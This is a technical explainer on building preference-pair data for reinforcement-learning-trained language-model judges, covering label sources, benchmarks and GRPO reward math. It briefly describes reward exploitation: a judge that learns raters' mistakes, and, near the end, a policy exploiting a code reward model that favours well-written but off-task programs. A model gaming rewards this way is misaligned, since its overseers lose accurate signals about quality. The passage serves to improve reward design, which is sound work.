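# Building training data for language-model judges trained by reinforcement learning

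## What a judge learns from and how the label becomes a reward

A language-model judge is a language model that reads a prompt and one or more responses, reasons about them in writing, and ends with a verdict on which response is better or how good a response is. Developers use judges to compare models, to pick the best of several candidate answers, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and each attempt becomes more or less likely to recur depending on its score. The policy is the model whose responses the judge reads, and it may later learn from the judge's verdicts. Judges are an alternative to human raters, who cost more and work more slowly, and to scalar reward models, which output one number per response and no reasoning.

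Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to train judges on preference pairs. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks the better response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected".

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes a prompt about Schrödinger's cat with two responses that differ by one word. Response A explains that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, with a cat in a sealed box both alive and dead until someone looks. Response B is the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". The label names A as the better response. Given this pair, a judge might write that a cat in two states at once is the textbook picture of superposition and that entanglement concerns linked particles, so A is better. This reasoning and verdict together are one rollout. The judge samples its words with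 some randomness, so another rollout on the same pair may end in a verdict for B. A scalar reward model that Liu and colleagues tried on the example gave the two answers 4.48 and 4.47, and gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong one.

### Input formats

A judge can read one response at a time, two side by side, or a longer list. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls these formats pointwise, pairwise and listwise. But *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the DeepSeek-GRM judge, uses "pointwise" for any judge that gives each response its own score, even if it reads several responses in the same prompt. DeepSeek-GRM can therefore score one response or many without changing format.

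Pairwise judging fits the data most directly because each label is already a choice between two responses. Its known weakness is position bias, where the verdict can depend on which response comes first. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on both orders of every pair, and it still reversed its verdict on 36.8% of test pairs when the responses swapped places.

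A pointwise judge sees one response at a time, so the order of responses can't bias it. But it needs a different kind of supervision, and hardly anyone has a large set of answers labeled with individual scores, such as 6.5 out of 10. Whitehouse and colleagues get around this by splitting each preference pair. The judge scores the chosen response from 0 to 10 in one rollout and the rejected response in another. The training code then compares the scores and gives the judge a reward of 1 if their order matches the label. If the superposition answer gets 8.0 and the entanglement answer 5.5, the reward is 1. If the scores are 8.0 and 8.5, the reward is 0, even though 8.0 may have been a sensible score for the superposition answer. The label fixes only the order, so scores of 9.1 and 9.0 get the same reward as 9 and 2, and the scores aren't tied to any absolute standard.

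On the same test pairs, the pointwise 8B judge ranked 53.8% correctly. The pairwise judge was right in both orders on 39.1%, or 43.9% after Whitehouse and colleagues changed its training to reward it only for being right in both orders. However, the pointwise judge tied on 9.4% of pairs, and its single scores are crude. With one score per response, their 70B pointwise judge matched human votes only 50.6% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the pairwise version. Averaging 32 scores per response raised the pointwise figure to 65.1%.

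The rule extends easily to lists. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek give their judge a reward of +1 if the response with the best label receives strictly the highest score, and −1 otherwise. The order of the remaining responses doesn't affect the reward.

### From label to reward to advantage

In the pairwise case the basic reward is about as simple as a reward can be:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict equals the label} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

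In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) instead use rewards of +1 and −1. They and Whitehouse's group also tried a bonus for correctly formatted output, but neither group found that it helped noticeably.

A raw reward does not yet tell the training algorithm how much to change the judge. Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a model that solves mathematics problems. For each pair, the judge produces a group of rollouts. The algorithm computes a reward for each and converts it into an advantage, which measures how the rollout did compared with the rest of its group:

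$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Every token in rollout $i$ receives the same advantage. The update makes tokens more likely in rollouts with a positive advantage and less likely in rollouts with a negative one. To limit these changes, the objective clips the ratio between each token's new and old probability, and a penalty term discourages the judge from drifting far from its starting point.

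If 7 of 8 rollouts in a group on the Schrödinger pair choose the superposition answer, the mean reward is 7/8 = 0.875 and the standard deviation is √(0.875 × 0.125) ≈ 0.331. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.875)/0.331 ≈ +0.38, and the wrong one gets (0 − 0.875)/0.331 ≈ −2.65. Advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the wrong rollout's advantage is as large in magnitude as the other seven combined.

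The exact figures depend on details that papers often leave out. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate varies with the group size and with the convention for the standard deviation; the sample version, which divides by 7 instead of 8 under the square root, gives +0.35 and −2.47 here. More generally, if a share $p$ of the rollouts match the label, each match gets $+\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each mismatch gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. An even split gives +1 and −1. With the 5 rollouts per prompt that Whitehouse and colleagues used, a single mismatch gets −2; with the 64 that *DeepSeekMath* used, it would get −7.9. (When all the rollouts agree, the numerators are zero and the pair teaches nothing.)

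The dissenter's number is so large because it is divided by the standard deviation. Without the division, the dissenter would get −0.875, less than twice the −0.5 for a mismatch in an evenly split group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the division as favoring questions on which the answers vary little in correctness, and mentions a proposal to drop it for that reason. The drawback of dropping it is that hard questions where only a few attempts succeed get less weight.

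The label affects the objective only through $r$. The probability ratios, the clipping and the drift penalty depend only on the text the judge produced and on how likely that text was. If the label is wrong, training reinforces the wrong verdicts and discourages the right ones, and no term in the objective corrects for the mistake. The objective doesn't check the reasoning either, so a rollout that argues badly but picks the right letter gets the same +0.38 on every token as one that argues well. This is a bigger worry for judges than for models solving math problems, because a verdict has only two possible values and a random guess will match the label half the time.

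Scalar reward models learn from the same pairs more directly. Their usual loss is $-\log \sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$, where $s$ is the model's score for a response and $\sigma$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1. Minimizing this loss raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. This method also assumes that the labels are correct.

### Treating an opinion as a checkable answer

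Mathematics and code suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the result. A program can also check a judge's verdict on responses to a request for a poem or for advice about a difficult colleague, because it only has to compare two letters, the verdict and the label. This comparison works equally well whatever the label is based on. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek write that the reward could come "seamlessly from any preference dataset". Chen and colleagues define the label for their whole training set as "ground truth".

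Whitehouse and colleagues describe their method as converting subjective prompts into verifiable tasks. Of their 22,000 training pairs, 5,000 come from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and in these the rejected response has the wrong final answer. The other 17,000 use prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For those, a model altered the user's request, and its answer to the altered request became the rejected response. The label isn't arbitrary, since it follows from how the pair was made, but it is "verifiable" because someone recorded it beforehand.

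A judge rewarded for matching imperfect labels still does best by choosing the truly better response, provided that errors fall at random and each label is right with probability $q > 1/2$. Choosing the better response then earns $q$ on average, and choosing the worse one earns $1-q$. But errors may follow a pattern. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2024) argues that on hard questions human raters may favor the response that is longer or merely seems more plausible. If they do, the judge maximizes its reward by predicting the raters' choices, including their mistakes. There may also be no truly better response, in which case $q$ has no meaning. The reward is still 0 or 1, so a training log doesn't show whether the judge found an arithmetic error or guessed a rater's taste.

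The label on the Schrödinger pair is open to dispute, even though human annotators verified the factual pairs in RM-Bench. In the standard quantum description, the cat's fate is entangled with the state of the radioactive atom in the box, so a physicist could fairly object that the "wrong" response isn't simply wrong. A judge that reached that objection through reasoning and picked B would score zero.

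### The benchmarks

Researchers measure the finished judge on benchmarks, which are mostly preference pairs as well. What their labels rest on matters just as much there.

*RewardBench* (2024) is the most widely used benchmark. It has about 3,000 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A high score is now weak evidence that a reward model will train a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

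*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instruction following, math, safety, staying on topic, and ties. In every area but ties, the judge must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing yields 25% instead of the usual 50%. The ties area uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good judge scores every valid color above every invalid one, without strongly preferring one valid color over another. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

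RM-Bench tests whether style distracts reward models from substance in chat, code, math and safety. Liu and colleagues wrote each chosen and rejected response in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting) and compared every chosen version with every rejected version. In the "hard" comparisons, the rejected response has the more elaborate style. Leading scalar reward models in 2024 had 46.6% accuracy on these, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

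JudgeBench has 350 pairs of responses to difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. In each pair, one response is objectively correct and the other is not. The same model generated both, so style is a weak clue to which is correct. Tan and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as errors.

RMB (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 49 real-world scenarios and tests both pairwise choices and the selection of the best response from a larger set. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes the benchmark's two aims as helpfulness and harmlessness. Malik and colleagues classify RMB's labels as reflecting agreement with human or model judges, not a check of correctness.

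Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, has two halves that later comparisons often report separately. PPE Preference contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. PPE Correctness contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses. The prompts come from exam questions, mathematics, graduate-level science, coding tasks with unit tests, and instructions that a program can check. PPE Correctness also relies on an assumption about preference, stated explicitly in the paper, that experts would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one.

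Scores on different benchmarks can't be compared directly. The 70B pairwise judge of Whitehouse and colleagues got 93.3% on RewardBench, 82.7% on RM-Bench, 72.9% on PPE Correctness, 66.3% on PPE Preference and 60.0% on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench figure counts only pairs judged correctly in both orders, which random guessing would achieve about a quarter of the time. On PPE Preference, the highest achievable score is below 100% because voters disagree with each other. Scores also date quickly. In 2024 Tan and colleagues found GPT-4o barely above chance on JudgeBench, while *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports 87% or more for Qwen 3.6-27B, though possibly under a different protocol. Comparisons within a single paper, with the same starting model and the same tests, are more durable evidence about training data.

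Whitehouse and colleagues compared their 8B judge with a version that also received a negative reward for wrong verdicts. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 1 and −1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Unless outputs with no readable verdict received some third value, the two runs used the same algorithm. Yet scores went from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench, from 73.4% to 70.8% on RM-Bench, and from 48.3% to 42.0% on a 205-pair test of instruction following. These differences look like ordinary variation between training runs, so a change of training data that moves a benchmark score by two or three points in a single run may have had no effect.

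## Human preference datasets and who labeled them

A preference label may come from a person who compared two responses, a model that scored them, or the way someone built the pair. Researchers loosely call labels from all three sources "human preference data", so a dataset's reputation is a poor guide to who or what decided which response was better.

### How NVIDIA built HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3

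Some of the best-documented human labels come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. Its annotators first rated each response separately on five-point scales for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) then released the same annotators' direct choices between the two responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) applied nearly the same procedure to 40,476 pairs: 18,638 general, 8,857 about code, 8,063 in languages other than English, and 4,918 about science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

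The HelpSteer3 prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. The code and multilingual prompts are from ShareGPT, a collection of about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered before April 2023. The general and STEM prompts are from WildChat, which runs to April 2024. For each prompt, two different models from a pool of 17 that were popular in August 2024 wrote the responses. The pool ranged from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to Nemotron 4 with 340 billion.

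Scale AI recruited the annotators for the general, STEM and code pairs, and Translated recruited those for the multilingual pairs. STEM annotators needed a relevant degree, code annotators needed work experience in software engineering, and multilingual annotators had to be fluent in the language. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Over half of the general annotators were in the United States, while the code annotators were mostly in the United States (25%), India (20%) and Egypt (15%).

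HelpSteer3 annotators first rejected unsuitable tasks, including requests for unsafe content, requests for medical, legal or financial advice, and questions that needed knowledge from after July 2024. The dataset therefore contains almost no dangerous requests, so a judge trained on it needs another dataset to learn about refusals.

For the remaining tasks, the annotator rated both responses and then chose one of seven options:

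| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −3 | Response 1 is much better |
| −2 | Response 1 is better |
| −1 | Response 1 is slightly better |
| 1 | Response 2 is slightly better |
| 2 | Response 2 is better |
| 3 | Response 2 is much better |
| −100 | Neither response is valid |

In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look harder for small differences. Annotators could use a search engine but not a chatbot, and they wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words for each choice.

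The guidelines put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and tell annotators to weigh mistakes instead of counting them. In one example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. A response that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong is rated above one that names England but gets the date and city right, because the user asked for the winner. If two responses seem tied, the annotator should slightly prefer the shorter one. This tie-break is sensible, but it means that some labels reflect only which response was shorter.

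Three to five people labeled each pair independently. Wang and colleagues then combined their scores as follows:

1. If any annotator chose "neither response is valid", they dropped the pair.
2. They kept the three scores closest to each other and discarded the rest.
3. If those three scores spanned more than 2 points, they dropped the pair.
4. They averaged the three scores and rounded to the nearest whole number.
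5. They released pairs that rounded to 0 but did not train scalar reward models on them.

The HelpSteer2 paper gives an example with scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the pair is discarded. With scores of −1, −1 and 1, the average rounds to 0 and the pair is not used in training. A pair can still be kept despite strong disagreement if the majority's scores are close together. If five annotators answer −3, −3, 2, 3 and 3, only 2, 3 and 3 are counted, and the pair enters the dataset with the label "Response 2 is much better", although two of the five annotators rated Response 1 much better.

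Wang and colleagues measure agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. On HelpSteer2, the raw choices had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the closest three scores and dropping pairs with widely spread scores raised it to 0.843, and removing the zeros raised it to 0.878. HelpSteer3's kappa of 0.890 was also measured after filtering. Some of the improvement surely comes from removing careless answers. But discarding the scores furthest from the others will raise agreement even if every annotator was careful, so 0.489 is the better guide to how much qualified people agree on such pairs.

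Weighted kappa also measures agreement between annotators, not the share of correct labels, and it penalizes large differences in score more than small ones. Two annotators who answer 1 and 3 agree on the winner, but kappa penalizes their difference at least as much as the difference between −1 and 1, where the annotators pick different winners. For a judge whose reward depends only on the winner, only the second difference matters.

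Filtering HelpSteer2 removed about 10% of tasks because annotators' ratings were too spread out, then 22% of the remainder because the preference score rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. People agreed most clearly on these pairs, so training on them gives a judge little exposure to close calls.

### Strength and reasons

Most judges trained by reinforcement learning use only the direction of the preference, but HelpSteer also records its strength. When Wang and colleagues trained a 49-billion-parameter reasoning judge with GRPO, they used it. Their judge predicts a helpfulness score for each response and a preference ranking, and its reward is

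$$R = -\left(|P_{h1}-G_{h1}| + |P_{h2}-G_{h2}| + |P_r-G_r|\right),$$

where $P$ is the judge's prediction, $G$ is the human value, $h1$ and $h2$ are the two helpfulness scores and $r$ is the ranking. (Output in the wrong format costs a further 100 points.) A rollout that picks the right response but exaggerates the difference loses a little, and one that picks the wrong response by a wide margin loses a lot. Rollouts that reach the same verdict can therefore get different rewards, which can't happen when the reward is simply 1 or 0.

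The strength values may not mean the same thing across the dataset. In the general, STEM and code parts, most scores cluster around −2 and 2, but in the multilingual part they cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer answers than Translated did, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier because they came from the older ShareGPT. Neither explanation works well alone. Scale AI also labeled HelpSteer2, where scores cluster around 0, and the code prompts also came from ShareGPT, but their scores cluster around −2 and 2.

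The annotators' written reasons give some idea of what they meant by "better". Wang and colleagues searched the reasons for keywords and found that 49.4% mentioned correctness, 49.5% clarity or structure, and 31.2% length or level of detail. The reasons are short, averaging 215 characters compared with 483 in HelpSteer2. Some groups now train on human-written reasons, but the usual reward doesn't use them.

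The annotators' criteria show up in the trained models. For code, annotators had to consider whether the response worked, had enough comments and followed an accepted coding style. A scalar reward model trained only on the code pairs was right on 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding pairs, where correctness alone decides the label. A model trained only on the STEM pairs got 66.7%. JudgeBench has only 42 coding pairs, so the gap is five pairs and proves little, but RM-Bench shows the same pattern. In its hard comparisons, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, the code-only model scored 52.2% and the STEM-only model 70.1%. The code labels weren't wrong, since programmers do care about comments, but they reflected style as well as the correctness that JudgeBench measures.

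### Votes, safety labels and ratings from GPT-4

Chatbot Arena collects human choices with far less supervision. Its visitors can pick a winner, declare a tie, or vote that "both are bad". The site's operators released a first batch of 33,000 conversations with votes in 2023. A vote doesn't record how strongly the voter preferred a response or why. Unlike HelpSteer annotators, voters have no guidelines, and only one person labels each pair, so that person's mistake or unusual taste becomes the label.

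In safety data, "better" can mean more helpful or less harmful, so the Safe-RLHF project at Peking University had annotators compare responses on each separately. Clear instructions for picking a neighbor's lock, for example, might be both the more helpful response and the more harmful one. The project's later release, PKU-SafeRLHF, contains about 167,000 preference labels on responses from models in the Llama family. It also grades how severe the harm in each response is, which is different from how strongly an annotator prefers one response over another. Anyone who trains a judge on this data has to decide whether to use the helpfulness preference or the harmlessness preference as the label, or how to combine them.

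WildGuard, another common source of safety data, consists of labeled prompts and responses rather than preference pairs. Its training set, which *WildGuard* (2024) introduced for training moderation tools, has 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with a response. The prompts include direct requests and adversarial ones that disguise their purpose. They come from model-written examples, real conversations and older sets that annotators wrote. The labels show whether the prompt is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. To get preference pairs, someone has to pair a refusal with a compliant answer to the same prompt and decide by rule which one is preferred.

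GPT-4, not people, rated the responses in UltraFeedback, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues released in 2023. The dataset has about 64,000 prompts with four model responses each. GPT-4 scored every response for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a rationale. The scores give a rough measure of preference strength and the rationales give reasons of a sort, but both come from GPT-4. The Allen Institute for AI built its Tülu 3 preference data in a similar way, with GPT-4o as the rater. The mix for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model has roughly 270,000 pairs, some of them with responses from the Tülu model then in training.

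Labels from a model are cheap and consistent, but they carry over the model's errors and biases. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 was only 86.0% accurate on RewardBench and tends to favor its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. They argue a little too strongly for human labels, since they were releasing a human-labeled set. Poor human labels are no better than model labels. The HelpSteer2 paper cites an earlier result in which a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored below 55% on RewardBench's difficult chat questions, close to guessing, whether it was trained on the model-labeled UltraFeedback or on HH-RLHF, which crowdworkers labeled for Anthropic in 2022.

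### What is inside Skywork-80K

Many recent judges learn from Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, which mixes several kinds of label. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, assembled it from public datasets to train scalar reward models. The exact count is 81,973 pairs:

| Source | Pairs | Share | Who wrote the responses | What decided the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | Six language models and some people | Human ratings of each response |
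| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | Errors in the rejected response, with GPT-4 as annotator |
| WildGuard | 6,709 | 8.2% | Eight models, including GPT-3.5 and Vicuna 7B | A rule about refusals |
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | 72.6% | Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 | Scores from ArmoRM, a scalar reward model |

Nearly three quarters of the labels come from a reward model. Magpie gave a Llama model only the opening of a conversation, so that it wrote a plausible user request, and then had it answer. ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored five answers to each request. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. A judge rewarded for matching these labels is learning to predict ArmoRM's ranking, and Liu and colleagues report that ArmoRM scores 76.8% on RewardBench's difficult chat questions.

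Math problems account for 29,657 of the Magpie pairs, about half of them and 36% of the whole set. Their labels also came from ArmoRM's scores, although a program could have checked the final answers to many of these problems.

Liu and colleagues list the annotator for the WildGuard labels as "Human", but their text describes a rule under which the refusal is better for a harmful prompt and the compliant answer is better for a harmless one. People may have tagged the prompts and responses, but nobody compared the two responses in a pair.

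HelpSteer2 supplies the remaining 8.8% of Skywork-80K. Liu and colleagues used its separate helpfulness ratings and kept pairs in which one response had the higher score. So, strictly speaking, no label in Skywork-80K came from a person choosing between the two responses. The HelpSteer2 team had tried this kind of conversion from ratings to pairs in early experiments and found the results "comparatively lackluster" for training reward models on pairs.

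Models also strongly influenced which pairs were included in the set. For Magpie, Liu and colleagues averaged ArmoRM's scores for the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, then kept the top 30% of math pairs, the top 30% of code pairs, and the top 10% of the rest. ArmoRM often scored the 8-billion-parameter Llama's answers above those of the 70-billion-parameter versions, which they attributed to a bias in ArmoRM. To correct for it, they subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores and 0.05 from those of the older 70-billion-parameter model. Both responses in a Magpie pair come from the same model, so the correction changed which pairs were kept but not which response was labeled as chosen. If ArmoRM misjudges answers from larger models in other ways, the labels still contain those mistakes.

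For WildGuard, they first left out the direct requests, because an early version of their reward model already handled them. Training on all the adversarial pairs then reduced the model's general accuracy more than it improved safety, so they kept only the adversarial pairs that the early version already got right. This improved safety and did little harm elsewhere, but it also removed every pair on which the rule and the model disagreed.

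Papers that use the set often describe it differently. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) says the set's sources went through "a combination of rule-based filtering and human verification", and calls the label in its own training pool the "ground-truth human label". For the set, it cites the paper on the successor, Skywork-Reward-V2, which did combine human and model labeling, so the description may come from there.

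### The 80K, 378K and 700K comparison

Skywork-80K became popular partly because of an experiment in the 2024 paper. Liu and colleagues trained scalar reward models on three sets: their final selection of 80K pairs, the 378K pairs they had selected from, and a mix of about 700K pairs that Dong and colleagues had published earlier that year. The 700K mix draws on eight sources, including UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Average accuracy on RewardBench was:

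| Starting model | 700K mix | 378K, unselected | 80K, selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9% | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.1% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Most of the gain came from changing the sources, although Liu and colleagues summarize the result as "quality over quantity". Going from the 700K mix to the 378K pool added 4.9 points for the Llama model and 4.5 for Gemma. Selecting 80K pairs from that pool added only 0.7 and 1.2, small enough to be ordinary variation between runs. The experiment shows that four fifths of the pool was unnecessary for this benchmark, which is useful because training on 80K pairs takes much less compute. It is weaker evidence that careful selection improved the reward model.

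The amount of training also differed. Two passes over 378K pairs come to 756,000 pairs, counting repeats, and two passes over the final set come to 164,000, although Liu and colleagues say they matched the number of updates across the three sets.

About 5,000 prompts in the Magpie Ultra part of Skywork-80K also resembled prompts in the RewardBench test. Liu and colleagues removed the overlapping prompts to make version 0.2, with about 77,000 pairs, and their scores rose slightly, to 93.1% and 94.3%. The 700K mix had about three times as many overlapping prompts, so overlap probably doesn't explain why it did worse. The Magpie Ultra part also has an unintended surface cue that reveals its labels, so the RM-R1 group left that part out.

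Skywork-80K looks less impressive on newer benchmarks. Wang and colleagues trained scalar reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on several datasets. The model trained on version 0.2 of Skywork-80K scored 73.6% on RM-Bench and 64.9% on JudgeBench. The one trained on HelpSteer2, which has less than a tenth as many pairs, scored 77.3% and 68.6%. Training on all of HelpSteer3 gave 78.5% and 68.9%, barely more than HelpSteer2. These differences are only a little larger than the variation between runs, and Wang and colleagues also made the HelpSteer datasets. Still, in this comparison, 7,000 careful human labels did at least as well as ten times as many labels that came mostly from a model.

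### Old responses in new judges

Both datasets are still in use. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues trained the RIGHTDIFF judge on about 109,000 pairs from Skywork-80K, HelpSteer3 and two smaller sets for math and code. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), from the same month, uses Skywork-80K in a pool of the same size. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), HelpSteer3 supplied 27.6% of a judge's 262,834 training examples. Each pair appears in both orders, so the judge was trained on about 36,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, which is most of the dataset. In October, *Judging the Justification* (2026) sampled about 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs for a judge trained with methods other than GRPO. *EnGRICH* (2026), also from October, combines Skywork-80K with the Tülu 3 data and with HH-RLHF, which dates from April 2022.

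By November 2026, the responses in Skywork-80K and HelpSteer3 were more than two years old. In 2025, Wang and colleagues criticized HH-RLHF because its responses came from models that were weak by that year's standards. The same criticism now applies to HelpSteer3, whose pool included 2-billion-parameter models. A judge trained on these pairs learns to spot the mistakes that models made in 2024. It gets less practice with the responses it will probably have to judge, which come from a much stronger policy and are nearly all correct, with an error in one place. The judge may also learn outdated facts. HelpSteer3 annotators marked down answers that were out of date as of July 2024, so a response that was current then could have won its pair and be wrong now.

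Some labels remain correct as they age. A proof step that was invalid in 2024 is still invalid, and refusing to help with a cake recipe is still unhelpful. Newer models can also screen old labels. Both November papers used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is much larger and newer than ArmoRM, to judge every pair, and discarded pairs where it disagreed with the stored label. Two models agree on each remaining Magpie label, but no person has confirmed it.

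An old labeler does not strictly limit the judge's accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' results, the 8-billion-parameter RIGHTDIFF judge scores 76.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 67.7% for ArmoRM. On RewardBench it scores 86.1%, below ArmoRM's 90.4%. The judge started from a newer model, used other training data and was rewarded for its reasoning as well as its verdict, so its lead on RM-Bench can't be attributed to the labels.

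We can't tell from these scores how much the age of the responses matters, because RewardBench and RM-Bench both date from 2024 and contain responses from the same generation of models as the training data. A judge could do well on both and still miss the errors of a 2026 policy. A fair test would be to collect responses to the same prompts from 2024 models and current ones, have the same people label both sets, train a judge on each, and compare the judges on fresh responses.

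## Pairs checked against known answers, tests and rules

For some prompts, a program can check whether a response is correct. A mathematics problem may come with a known answer. A programming task may come with unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. An instruction such as "use exactly three bullet points" can be written as a rule that a few lines of code check. A correct response and an incorrect one to the same prompt then form a verifiable pair. Once the problems exist, labeling takes little work because no annotator or reward model has to rank the responses.

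As in PPE Correctness, labeling pairs this way means treating a correct response as always better than an incorrect one. A hard-to-follow solution with the right final number ranks above a clear one with a mistake in its last line. That ranking is easier to accept when the user wants the number than when the user is a student who wants to understand the method.

### From one problem to fifteen pairs

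Take the question of how many positive divisors 360 has. The answer is 24: since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, adding one to each exponent and multiplying gives 4 × 3 × 2. A developer turns the problem into pairs as follows:

1. Sample several solutions, say 8, from a language model, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Extract the final answer from each solution and compare it with 24.
3. Sort the solutions into correct and incorrect.
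4. Pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and label the correct one as chosen.

Suppose 5 of the 8 solutions reach 24, and the other 3 multiply the exponents without adding one and get 6. Pairing each correct solution with each incorrect one gives 5 × 3 = 15 pairs. In general, $k$ correct solutions out of $n$ give $k(n-k)$ pairs, which is largest when half are correct. But a judge learns less from 15 pairs on one problem than from 15 pairs on different problems, because the pairs reuse the same eight solutions and the judge can get them all right by working out that the answer is 24.

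The last step is impossible if the solutions are all correct or all wrong. If the model solves the problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that $n$ attempts include both kinds is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

With 8 attempts, the chance of getting at least one correct and one wrong solution is 99% for a problem that the model solves half the time, 34% for one it solves 95% of the time, and 8% for one it solves 99% of the time. The developer needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one wrong solution to a problem that the model solves 95% of the time. Problems that the model almost never solves are just as unlikely to produce both a correct and a wrong solution.

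The procedure therefore favors problems of medium difficulty for the model that wrote the solutions. The resulting pairs may still be easy or hard for the judge, so some developers also select pairs by the judge's pass rate.

### Four sets of checked pairs

In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) made the MATH pairs that Whitehouse and colleagues later reused for J1. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a judge trained with GRPO on a much larger collection. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained TIR-Judge, which can run Python code while it reasons. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built pairs for a scalar reward model that scores programs without running them.

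| Source | Problems | Who wrote the responses | Check | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | MATH | Mixtral 8x22B | Final answer | 4,141 |
| *Reward Reasoning Model* | WebInstruct-verified, Skywork-OR1, Big-Math-RL, DAPO-Math | Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Rule-based answer checker | About 180,000 |
| Xu and colleagues | MATH, DAPO-Math, WebInstruct, Loong; Tülu 3 instructions | Qwen3 8B and 14B, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 12B | Known solutions; functions that test instructions | Part of a set of about 26,000 |
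| Zhu and colleagues | DeepCoder | Qwen3-8B-Base during GRPO training | Every unit test | 52,574 |

J1 probably has fewer checked pairs than the 5,000 Whitehouse and colleagues report. They say they adopted the data of Saha and colleagues, who counted 4,141 pairs from MATH and 17,588 from WildChat. Both accounts total about 22,000 pairs, so the difference may just be loose rounding.

*Reward Reasoning Model* describes a collection of 420,000 pairs, of which 180,000 (43%) were checked. But checked pairs supplied only one in eight training examples for the 32-billion-parameter judge and none for the 7-billion-parameter judge. Before pairing the responses, the developers removed the intermediate thinking that R1-style models write, so the judge reads only the finished solution.

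Xu and colleagues built their instruction pairs from Tülu 3 prompts that constrain wording or structure. A function checks whether each response obeys the constraint, and each pair combines a response that passes with one that fails. The full set of 26,000 pairs also includes human-labeled ones from HelpSteer3, Safe-RLHF and other sources. Because the benchmarks also draw on MATH and similar collections, Xu and colleagues removed training prompts that shared eight consecutive tokens with a test prompt.

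Zhu and colleagues collected their responses while training a policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, on DeepCoder's 24,000 programming problems for 250 GRPO steps, with 8 attempts per problem. They used programs that passed every test as chosen responses and programs that failed at least one as rejected responses. They discarded attempts from the first 100 steps, probably because the policy was still writing fragments of code. They also augmented about 30% of the data with mismatched examples, in which the rejected response is a program written for a different problem. Without such examples, a reward model might give high scores to well-written code that ignores the problem, and a policy trained on those scores could exploit that.

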